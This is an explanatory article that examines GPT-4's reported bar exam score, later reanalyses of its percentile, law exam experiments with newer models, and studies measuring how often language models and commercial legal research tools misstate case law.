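# How good is AI at law? The bar exam claim, legal hallucinations and fabricated citations

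## GPT-4's bar exam score and OpenAI's top 10% claim

In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company said GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Three months later, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. On its own, the exam score suggests that the technology had reached the level of a good young lawyer, while the court case suggests that no lawyer could trust it with a citation. These can both be true only if passing the bar exam and doing legal work are different abilities, and lawyers and researchers have argued since then about how different they are.

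A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a vast collection of public documents, such as internet pages, and licensed ones. OpenAI said the collection included correct and incorrect solutions to problems, and both weak and strong reasoning. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company adjusted the model toward the kind of answer users want. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's ability on exams came from the first stage, and the second did not improve it.

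A language model works by predicting the next word, which does not require that the resulting sentence be true. A model trained on thousands of legal documents has learned what a case citation looks like, and it can produce a perfectly formed one for a case that no court ever decided. Engineers call confident output with no basis in fact hallucination. A *legal* hallucination is any output that misstates the law or legal facts, including invented cases and wrong descriptions of real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also contains the exam claim, warned that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and can be confidently wrong, though it scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on internal tests of factual accuracy. The report also found that the model's confidence in an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was right after the first stage of training,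 but a worse guide after the second.

### The exam and the experiment

Each American state licenses its own lawyers, and most states use the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The exam takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400. Half of the points come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from two written parts, often called "the essays". The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) has six essay questions, and the Multistate Performance Test (MPT) has two practical tasks in which candidates use a file of facts and a few legal materials to draft a document such as a memo. States set their own pass marks, mostly between 260 and 270. New York and Illinois require 266, and Arizona had the highest pass mark in 2023, at 273. In general only the total counts, so a high MBE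 score can make up for low essay scores.

Two law professors, Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, had already tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the exam. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), they reported that it failed, with 50.3% correct on its best settings, and predicted that a model would pass within eighteen months. A model did so in less than three. With early access to GPT-4, they worked with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo to test it on the whole exam. Their draft, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023), appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement. A journal published the revised version under the same title thirteen months later (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024).

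Gao and Arredondo worked for Casetext, a legal technology company that Arredondo had co-founded. Casetext had launched CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, on March 1. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported that the company then confirmed the product ran on GPT-4. So half of the team had a commercial interest in a good result. The authors disclosed the affiliation and put the model's written answers online for anyone to check, which makes the conflict of interest less of a concern, though it matters more for the essays, where the score depended on the authors' judgment.

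The researchers took the multiple-choice questions from a full-length practice exam that the NCBE had assembled from real past questions, and the written questions from the July 2022 exam. They tested the model "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples, and averaged three runs for each multiple-choice setting.

GPT-4's training data may have included the exam questions and their answers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues asked OpenAI to check each question, and reported that none was in the training data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical article on language models in legal practice, argued that one must assume every earlier bar exam question was potentially in the training data, and that OpenAI had not documented whether anyone had checked. The second point is wrong, since OpenAI wrote that it checked all the exams it reported, rescored each without any questions found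 in the training data, and kept the lower score. The first point is harder to dismiss because OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it built its dataset, so no outsider can repeat the check. The doubt seems stronger for the multiple-choice questions, which came from older exams, than for the essays, which came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after most of GPT-4's training data ends.

On the written half of the exam, GPT-4 had some help that human candidates do not get. Each essay question contains three or four subquestions, and the researchers found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received them one at a time. They therefore split every question and lightly reworded the parts into complete sentences. They split the practical tasks in the same way. This was probably a modest advantage because the exam prints the subquestions anyway, but human candidates have to divide thirty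 minutes among them.

Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, then graded the answers by comparing them with the "representative good answers" that state bar associations publish. These are real candidates' answers that are better than a bare pass but not necessarily perfect. The two graders debated each score and tried to err on the low side. They also showed samples to peers, whose marks were as high or higher. The draft calls these samples "blinded", which the published version changes to "selected". The authors acknowledged that they could not reproduce the NCBE's grading process and invited readers to judge the answers for themselves.

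### What GPT-4 scored

| Part | Task | Points available | GPT-4's result | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 75.7% correct | 157 |
| MEE | 6 essays | 120 | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 |
| MPT | 2 drafting tasks | 80 | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 |
| Total | | 400 | | 297 |

The average student gets about 68% of the multiple-choice questions right. GPT-4 beat the student average in five of the seven subjects and scored below it in constitutional law and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Its best subject was contracts, at 88.1% against 70% for students. Its worst was civil procedure, at 61.1%, but students also find that subject hard and averaged 59%. The oddest result was in torts, where GPT-4 ranked the correct answer last of the four on roughly 15% of questions.

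A mark of 4 on the essays generally counts as passing. GPT-4's marks ranged from 5.0 on evidence to 3.5 on civil procedure, where it misjudged whether a federal court had jurisdiction once another party joined the suit. It also made mistakes on dividing the assets of an invalid trust and on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a rule of property law. Its results on the practical tasks surprised the authors more. These tasks are set in a fictional jurisdiction, and candidates must use only the law in the packet they are given, even where it contradicts the law they know. The authors had expected GPT-4's knowledge of real law to cause mistakes on these tasks, but it largely avoided them.

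The total of 297, the sum of 157, 84 and 56, is best read as an estimate. The 157 is a converted score, since 75.7% of 200 would be only about 151. The written scores match a straight proportion, as 84 is exactly 4.2/6 of 120 and 56 is exactly 4.2/6 of 80. On a real exam, however, examiners scale the written half to the MBE so that both have about the same average and spread, as Eric Martínez explains in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023). What a 4.2 is worth therefore depends on how the other candidates wrote.

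GPT-4's pass leaves plenty of room for grading error. With 157 points from the multiple-choice half, it needed 116 of the 200 written points to reach even Arizona's passing mark. By the same proportional arithmetic, that is an average of just under 3.5 out of 6, so the graders would have had to be too generous by about 0.7 points per answer for the result to change in any state. The earlier version of ChatGPT scored 213 and would have failed in every state.

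### Where "the top 10%" came from

A percentile depends on the comparison group as well as the score. The NCBE publishes no percentiles for the UBE. Katz and his co-authors wrote almost entirely about scores in their March 2023 draft, and gave a percentile only in a footnote for readers who might find a UBE score hard to interpret. They wrote that GPT-4's combined score was "approaching the 90th percentile", based on a chart "from a recent exam administration", but did not say which administration.

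OpenAI put the figure in the opening paragraph of its announcement and in the abstract of its technical report. The wording grew stronger, from "approaching the 90th percentile," which is strictly just outside the top 10%, to "around" the top 10% in the report's abstract and "falls in" the top 10% in its introduction. An appendix cites score distributions for the SAT, the GRE and several other exams, but Martínez checked those references and found nothing on the bar exam. The announcement credits the four researchers and refers readers to their paper for further analysis. The paper's source for the percentile is a footnote that relies on a chart it does not identify.

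OpenAI reported a score of 298 and the researchers reported 297, a difference that doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed. According to another footnote in the draft, 297 is based on the average multiple-choice result, and the best combination of prompt and settings would have given 298 or higher, which probably explains the difference.

Most of the coverage repeated the percentile without the hedge. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's own university, put the model "in the 90th percentile", and so did Karen Sloan of Reuters. An article on the legal news site JD Supra claimed the 90th percentile for the multiple-choice and written halves separately, though the footnote gave a percentile only for the combined score.

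The missing chart turned up in May 2023. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers' benchmark was the February 2019 exam in Illinois, and Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, objected that February sittings draw many people who have already failed once. Katz and Bommarito stood by their figure and called it conservative because they had excluded the model's high essay scores and compared the model with pre-pandemic candidates, who may have learned more. They also promised to correct misunderstandings in the final version. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

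### Whether the exam measures legal ability

The draft paper concluded that language models "can meet the standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all jurisdictions". The published version dropped that sentence from its conclusion and called the exam "arguably designed", rather than designed, to evaluate legal knowledge and skills. Both versions end by announcing the arrival of the "legal force multiplier", a technology that lets the same number of lawyers serve many more people. Katz hoped it would reach those who could never afford a lawyer. Both versions also warn that GPT-4 may hallucinate sources, misread facts or breach ethical requirements, and recommend keeping a "human in the loop" to supervise it.

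The NCBE responded at the time that lawyers have skills from education and experience that "AI cannot currently match". It gave no argument for this and had an obvious stake in the claim. Martínez does give reasons. One is that the UBE covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, so knowing the material is not the same as knowing the law that governs a client's case. Another is that practicing law does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

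Both objections also apply to human candidates, and states still license people based on this exam. But a human candidate has about seven years of higher education, and the exam samples what those years were supposed to teach. It is therefore reasonable to infer from a good score that the person can also do related things the exam didn't test. There is much less reason to infer this about a language model. The objection about multiple choice is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 passed the written half too, including the MPT, which resembles a junior lawyer's work fairly closely, although it is worth only a fifth of the points.

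Martínez's remaining objection is that human candidates sit the exam from memory, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it in effect sits the exam with the books open, so comparing it with people overstates its ability. Andreas Oranje (2023), who runs the NCBE's assessment programs, took a similar argument further in the organization's magazine, writing that he was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not scored perfectly. He reasoned that anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world ought to be able to work out every answer. He attributed the shortfall partly to training data that mixes experts with a great many people who are wrong.

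Comparing GPT-4 to a candidate with an open book is useful but can mislead, because such a candidate can look up a rule and confirm that it is there. GPT-4, as tested, had no text to consult outside the MPT packets. It relied on what it had retained from training, which was enough to score 88% in contracts and 61% in civil procedure. Where it had not retained a rule, it could produce something plausible instead of leaving a blank. On the bar exam, such an error loses a few points. Candidates pick from printed answers, write essays from memory, or use the library in the packet, and they never have to find a real decision and cite it to a judge.

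## Martínez's reanalysis and later results on law exams

GPT-4's score of 298 beats about 90% of one group of bar candidates and about 45% of another. Eric Martínez compared that score with four groups in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (preprint May 2023, journal publication March 2024). Each group contains fewer weak candidates than the one before, so GPT-4's rank falls each time.

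| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February 2019 | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

### The four groups

Illinois published percentile charts for its own bar exam, which was similar but not identical to the UBE, until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 290 was at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th. Katz and his co-authors therefore read the chart correctly when they wrote that GPT-4 was "approaching" the 90th.

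The February chart makes GPT-4 look better than it should because so many of the candidates are repeaters. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of the state's repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median candidate on the February 2019 chart scored about 264, two points below Illinois's current pass mark.

GPT-4 drops to the 68th percentile when compared with July candidates, whose median score was about 282. Comparing it with all of them is probably the plainest reading of OpenAI's phrase "test takers". But about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters too, and they score some 16 points lower than first-timers on the MBE. GPT-4 falls to the 62nd percentile among first-timers, and to the 45th among first-timers who passed.

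Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, considers first-time test takers the fairest comparison, unless the goal is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, in which case he would use people who passed. He acknowledges a problem with using people who passed in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. He compares the exam to a military fitness test in which someone who needs a seven-minute mile has little reason to train for a faster one. Bar candidates gain almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so their scores may understate what they could do, which weakens any percentile on this exam, including his.

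### Working out the percentiles

There is no public chart for first-timers, so Martínez estimated one. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its average and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The NCBE reports that first-timers average 143.8 on the MBE. Examiners scale the written half to match the MBE, so he used 143.8 for that half too, giving an average of 287.6 for the whole exam.

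For the standard deviation he turned to New York, which has the most candidates. On a bell curve, the share of people below a given score determines how many standard deviations that score lies from the average. Call that number z. Then

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

where z comes from the share of first-timers who fail. Martínez doesn't print the result, but his table of percentiles implies about 35 points. With New York's pass mark of 266, that corresponds to roughly 27% of first-timers failing.

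GPT-4's position follows directly:

(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

A score 0.30 standard deviations above the average is higher than about 62% of scores. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is about 31% of first-timers, and GPT-4 had beaten all of them. It is left with the other 31 percentage points, out of a group that is now 69% of its original size:

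(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile here, while its results section gives the 45th. Martínez's table puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile, so the abstract's figure may be based on the rounded score.

Martínez applied the same method to each half of the exam separately. GPT-4 scored 140 on the essays, slightly below the average of 143.8, which put it at the 42nd percentile. When he excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, GPT-4 fell to the 15th percentile.

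### Testing the assumptions

The estimate combines a national average with a single state's pass rate, and the spread of 35 it produces looks too wide. That is about double the spread of each half of the exam, which would require candidates' scores on the two halves to be almost perfectly correlated. It also implies that 7% of first-time takers score above 340, but only about 1% of all candidates did so on the Illinois July chart.

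The result depends little on the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile of first-timers and about the 49th of those who passed. With a standard deviation of 40, it would be at the 60th percentile of first-timers and the 41st of those who passed. An earlier version of the paper estimated the spread from the Illinois chart instead, and Martínez reports that the two methods agree. The bell curve seems a reasonable assumption, since published MBE scores roughly follow one and GPT-4's total is near the middle, where the exact shape matters less than at the top.

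The essay cutoff of 135 is harder to defend. Only the total counts on the UBE, so some people pass with essay scores below 135. GPT-4's essays scored higher than theirs, but Martínez leaves these people out by assuming that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on the essays. In a footnote, he calls the assumption implausible but argues that the errors in the two halves cancel out on average. They probably don't for the essays. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75 (an illustrative value), GPT-4's essays would be at about the 19th percentile of people who passed. That is still low, but the 15th percentile figure is an estimate and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

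### Checking the score itself

All of this assumes that the 298 is correct. Martínez also tried to reproduce it, and succeeded on the multiple-choice half. He used the original two prompts and five settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Over 50 runs, compared with 18 in the original experiment, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, close to the 75.7% that Katz and his colleagues had reported. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

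Larger changes to the prompt affected GPT-4's score. When Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" above each question, accuracy fell to 70.9%. When he first gave the model several sample questions with worked answers, it rose to 79.5%. He converted these results to MBE scores of about 150 and 164, which are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. On this half of the exam, changing the prompt can therefore shift GPT-4's percentile more than changing the comparison group from February candidates to people who passed.

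He could not check the essays in the same way, because two of the original authors had graded them using their own judgment. He first objects that they used no official rubric. The NCBE gives its graders detailed guidelines and a point sheet for each question, but Katz and his colleagues worked from Maryland's sample answers, and nobody outside the state's board knows what marks those answers received. The two graders were legal experts but reported no training in marking bar exams. They did not grade blind, and they did not calibrate their marks as official graders do, by first scoring the same 30 essays of mixed quality until their marks agree.

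Martínez also suspects that the marks were generous because GPT-4 did poorly on other writing exams. OpenAI put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement English Literature, for instance, a high school exam. This is weak evidence, since an essay about a novel and an essay applying the hearsay rule reward quite different things. The procedural complaints are stronger. He calculates that if the true essay score were just nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th. (He also puts it below the 5th percentile of people who passed, but that is partly an artifact, because 131 is under his own cutoff.)

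Martínez still accepts that GPT-4 passed, since the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" for it to have failed. He also thinks the progress from GPT-3.5 was impressive, and estimates it as a rise from the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 62nd.

### The reply from Katz and Bommarito

Katz and Bommarito gave Reuters two reasons for calling the 90th percentile conservative, but neither answers Martínez's point about February candidates. The first was that the estimate left out GPT-4's high essay scores. Its true score may therefore have been above 297, but that doesn't affect which candidates it should be compared with. The second was that their comparison group sat the exam before the pandemic, but the July chart that gives the 68th percentile is also from before the pandemic, in 2018. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of published score distributions makes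 any conversion difficult.

In the main text of the published version, Katz and colleagues give no percentile for the whole exam and do not discuss Martínez's criticism, though they list his preprint among their references. They keep to the claim that GPT-4 passed, which neither side disputes.

### Law school exams since GPT-4

Law school exams avoid part of this problem because the comparison group is a known class of students. At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek and other law professors have given their own final exams to a series of OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, would have received grades from B+ to D. In spring 2025, the professors tested o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*,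 o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B.

o3 got a B in administrative law because its training data didn't include the Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron*, the leading case on when courts should defer to a government agency's reading of a statute. It therefore applied law that was no longer valid. It got a B+ in secured transactions after the professors forgot to give it an important part of the instructions. When they gave o3 one professor's full class notes, about 70,000 words, it did slightly worse than without them, but they tried this only once.

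In spring 2026 the group repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning-effort setting. The model received two A+s, a B+ and five other grades in the A range. In TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, the professors call these grades good but "far short of superhuman", and suggest that progress on law exams may have leveled off.

That reading depends on whether o3's results in administrative law and secured transactions count. On a plain average of all the grades, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than o3. It did worse only if those two results are excluded. It seems fair to discount the missing instructions, but less fair to discount the overruled case, since a lawyer who relies on one has made a serious mistake whatever the reason. A model that already gets several A+s also can't improve much on this scale. The professors acknowledge that, with only eight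 exams a year, the apparent plateau may be noise.

The 2025 grading was also not fully blind. The professors planned a later round in which the registrar would paste the model's answers into the normal exam software, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, to see whether they could tell which answers were the model's.

### Bar exams in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the original GPT-4 test comes from Descrybe, a company that sells a legal AI system. In March 2026, Descrybe (2026) announced that its system had answered all 200 questions of an NCBE practice exam correctly, apparently the same exam that Katz and his colleagues had used. On the same questions, ChatGPT 5.2 got 187 right, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. Descrybe's own score deserves some suspicion, but the company had no motive to inflate its competitors' scores, and even the lowest of those, 88.5%,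 is well above GPT-4's 75.7%. Descrybe concedes that the questions, which anyone can buy, may have been in the training data of any of the systems.

The three general models gave a total of 52 wrong answers, 49 of them with a confident, well-organized explanation. Usually the model had applied the wrong legal standard or misapplied the right one. Descrybe concludes that checking one model against another is no reliable substitute for a correct answer. However, of the 40 questions that at least one model got wrong, all three got only one wrong. A user who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have found almost every error.

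Essays remain harder for the models than multiple choice. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human score on every multiple-choice exam. On written papers covering procedure, ethics and leading cases, all five graders gave it a lower total than the human comparison, by 9 to 50 points. It did about as well as the human comparison in ethics but worse in procedure and leading cases.

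A Thai experiment meets most of Martínez's objections to the original essay grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained bar examiners write new questions, so no model could have seen them before. Eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar answered three essay questions on commercial law. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets that the people used, and did not tell the examiners that any answers came from AI.

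Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best human. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. The human average was 12, and the usual pass mark for three questions is 15. The paper's text counts two models as passing, but its table shows three. That is about the same pass rate as for the humans, 15 of whom passed. The models did worst on a question about partnerships, which required candidates to separate the rules on how partners manage the business among themselves from the rules on what they owe outsiders. GPT-5.4 Pro got 2 out of 10 on it, and two other models got zero.

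The same experiment suggests how much calibration matters. The researchers had all three examiners mark a sample of the answers independently, using the official grading regulation and a model answer but without first comparing their standards. One candidate reached the right result but left out the decisive section of the code. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. If trained graders with an official rubric can differ by that much, an average of 4.2 out of 6 from two untrained graders is imprecise and could be too high or too low.

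Experts gave much lower marks to essays that models wrote for the Japanese bar exam. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) collected 189 answers from GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all older models by then, and had seven law faculty experts grade them, one for each subject. The average was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 is an automatic fail. The o3 model, which had earned A+s in Maryland, averaged about 30. Differences in language, legal system and grading scale must account for some of that gap, and the researchers caution against comparing their marks with those of real candidates. Still, an A+ at one law school is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do under another country's law.

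The experts' comments show that some errors were easier to fix than others. Without examples, the models often answered in bullet points, the wrong format for the exam, but a few sample answers largely corrected this. Giving the models the relevant statutes cut the share of comments about missing or incorrect statutes from 34% to 17%. Weak application of the law to the facts declined less, from 36% of the commented answers when the models had no help to 28% when they had both sample answers and statutes.

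Choi and colleagues also had a law graduate check every law and precedent that the models mentioned. About 15% of the 2,575 references to laws and 67% of the 441 references to precedents were false. Without help, o3, the model with the best marks, scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o, but 35% of its references were false, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's.

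## The Stanford studies of how often AI misstates the law

A lawyer writing a brief, unlike a bar candidate, needs to know what particular courts decided in particular cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure how well language models know those decisions. They asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases, and the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The group, mostly at Stanford, then tested the research tools that legal publishers were selling as a solution. Those tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

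### Three kinds of hallucination

Dahl and colleagues classify hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. It can conflict with the prompt, as when a lawyer pastes in a court opinion and the model summarizes it incorrectly. It can conflict with the training data, as when a law firm trains a model on its own memos and the model produces an argument that appears in none of them. Or it can conflict with the facts, as when a model misstates what a court held.

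The researchers measured only conflicts with the facts. A lawyer may welcome a new argument or a summary that drops an irrelevant detail, but cannot use a wrong statement of binding law.

A developer can't always reduce all of these at once. If a user's question contains a mistake, a model that sticks to the question has to misstate the law. Dahl and colleagues suggest that people without a lawyer may be safest with a model that challenges the question, while experienced lawyers may prefer one that follows their instructions.

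### Fourteen questions about federal cases

The researchers drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals below it, and the federal district courts, where trials take place. They wrote fourteen questions. The easiest asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones asked about the opinion's content, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed a lower court's decision. The hardest asked for things a lawyer would normally have to read the case to find, such as its central holding (the legal principle it stands for). In total, the researchers sent more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

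For nine of the questions, existing databases contained the right answer. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave its likeliest answer, and compared the answers with the records:

error rate = answers that differ from the record / questions asked

If the record shows that the Ninth Circuit decided a case and the model names the Second Circuit, that is one error. A refusal to answer doesn't count as an error.

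No database lists every case's central holding in a form that a program can check. For the other five questions, the researchers therefore asked each model the same thing twice, at a higher temperature, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other:

error rate ≥ contradictory pairs / all pairs

If one answer says the court approved a police search and the other says it ruled the same search illegal, at least one is wrong. But this method misses any error that a model repeats. When the researchers asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to answer that the case ended there. The Court often sends cases back to lower courts for further proceedings, but GPT-4's answers usually agreed with each other, so its measured error rate was only 8%. Dahl and colleagues therefore present these figures as lower bounds.

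A contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so the figure is a minimum for how often a model errs at least once in two tries. The guaranteed minimum for a single answer is half that. The study also asked these five questions about only 100 cases from each level of court.

### What the models got wrong

GPT-4 did best overall. Its error rates on four of the questions, without worked examples in the prompt, were:

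| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | not asked |
| What is the central holding? (contradictions) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The perfect score in the first row means little because the prompt included each case's citation, and the *U.S. Reports* series contains only Supreme Court decisions. For the lower courts, the model had to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts. GPT-4 did about as well as a coin toss on whether a court of appeals had affirmed or reversed.

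A chatbot's assurance that a case was real was weak evidence that it was, because the models tended to say yes whether or not the case existed. GPT-3.5 was wrong less than 5% of the time when asked whether a case existed, but every case in that test was real. When the researchers asked about invented cases, this tendency led to errors.

The models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, measured by how later decisions cite them. They were most accurate on cases from 1953 to 1969 and less accurate on the oldest and newest ones. Among the courts of appeals, they did well on the circuits that include New York and California. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so prominence among lawyers doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy.

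### False premises and misplaced confidence

The researchers also asked questions that contained a mistake. In one test they asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented in that case. GPT-4 went along with the mistake 69% of the time for Supreme Court cases and 84% for courts of appeals. In another they asked when the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled, and GPT-4 gave an answer 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted either mistake, but often because it denied that the real case or judge existed, and a model that rejects everything does well on this test.

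Wrong answers would matter less if the models were unsure of them. To estimate confidence, the researchers asked a question ten more times and counted how often the model repeated its main answer. They compared that confidence with how often the model was right. The average gap was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did. This fits OpenAI's finding that the second stage of GPT-4's training made its confidence less reliable.

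The 58% figure is a reasonable measure of GPT-4's recall of a typical published federal case, but a poor estimate of how often a lawyer using AI now gets a wrong answer. The models date from 2023 and had no search tools. The random sample included many rarely cited cases, and some questions, such as who wrote an opinion, are ones a lawyer seldom needs a chatbot to answer. In the study's favor, the models did worst on the courts where most people's cases begin, and most people with a legal problem never reach the Supreme Court.

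### Giving the model a law library

Legal publishers' main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a database for documents related to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model alone relies on what it retained from training, while a RAG system finds the case record and reads the date from it. GPT-4 did not really have this kind of open-book access when it took the bar exam. Supplying the text does help. In the Japanese bar exam experiment, Choi and colleagues found that every model gave fewer false references when it had the relevant statutes.

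*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching for law is harder than looking up a date. Many legal questions can't be answered from a single document, because the rule has developed over a series of decisions. Search systems also usually look for similar wording, which may come from the wrong state, an overruled case or a different area of law. When the researchers asked one tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept.

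The Stanford researchers also asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case by another judge. The search had probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's name.

### Testing the legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions to test three commercial tools and GPT-4. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't afterward select the ones that made the tools fail.

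They graded every answer by hand for correctness and for grounding, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim. Take the correct statement that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It is grounded if the tool cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is misgrounded if the tool cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if the tool cites nothing. The researchers counted an answer as:

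- accurate if it was correct and grounded;
- incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or cited nothing for a correct answer;
- hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

To check the grading, another grader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first marks, and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
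| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools, so searching a legal database did help. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides written by its publisher's own lawyers, had a lower rate mainly because it often didn't answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, it hallucinated in nearly half of the rest, compared with about 44% for Westlaw's tool and about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

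The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The researchers told it to cite cases, although it had no database to search, and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". These instructions made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but probably also encouraged it to guess.

All of these rates come from deliberately difficult questions. Magesh and colleagues chose them to test the claim that RAG had solved hallucination, and they warn against reading the results as the error rate in everyday use. They still consider the tools valuable as a first step in research.

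### A bankruptcy rule that does not exist

In one such error, Westlaw's tool stated that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional". A jurisdictional deadline limits the court's power, so a judge cannot hear a late filing even if the other side never objects. A lawyer who believed the answer might advise a client to give up on a late claim that a court could still hear.

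The rule contains no such paragraph. The tool seems to have taken the idea from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that its search had found, and it presented the idea as the text of a federal rule. The decision is probably no longer good law, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that the deadlines in a closely related rule are not jurisdictional.

Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%, so better search alone would not fix most of them. One answer can have several causes. Several of Westlaw's answers gave the opposite of a court's actual holding. Another described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval was the most common cause, at 47%.

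False premises caused few of the problems. The tools and GPT-4 often corrected them, a much better result than in the 2024 study, but the false-premise questions were different and there were only 22.

### "Hallucination-free"

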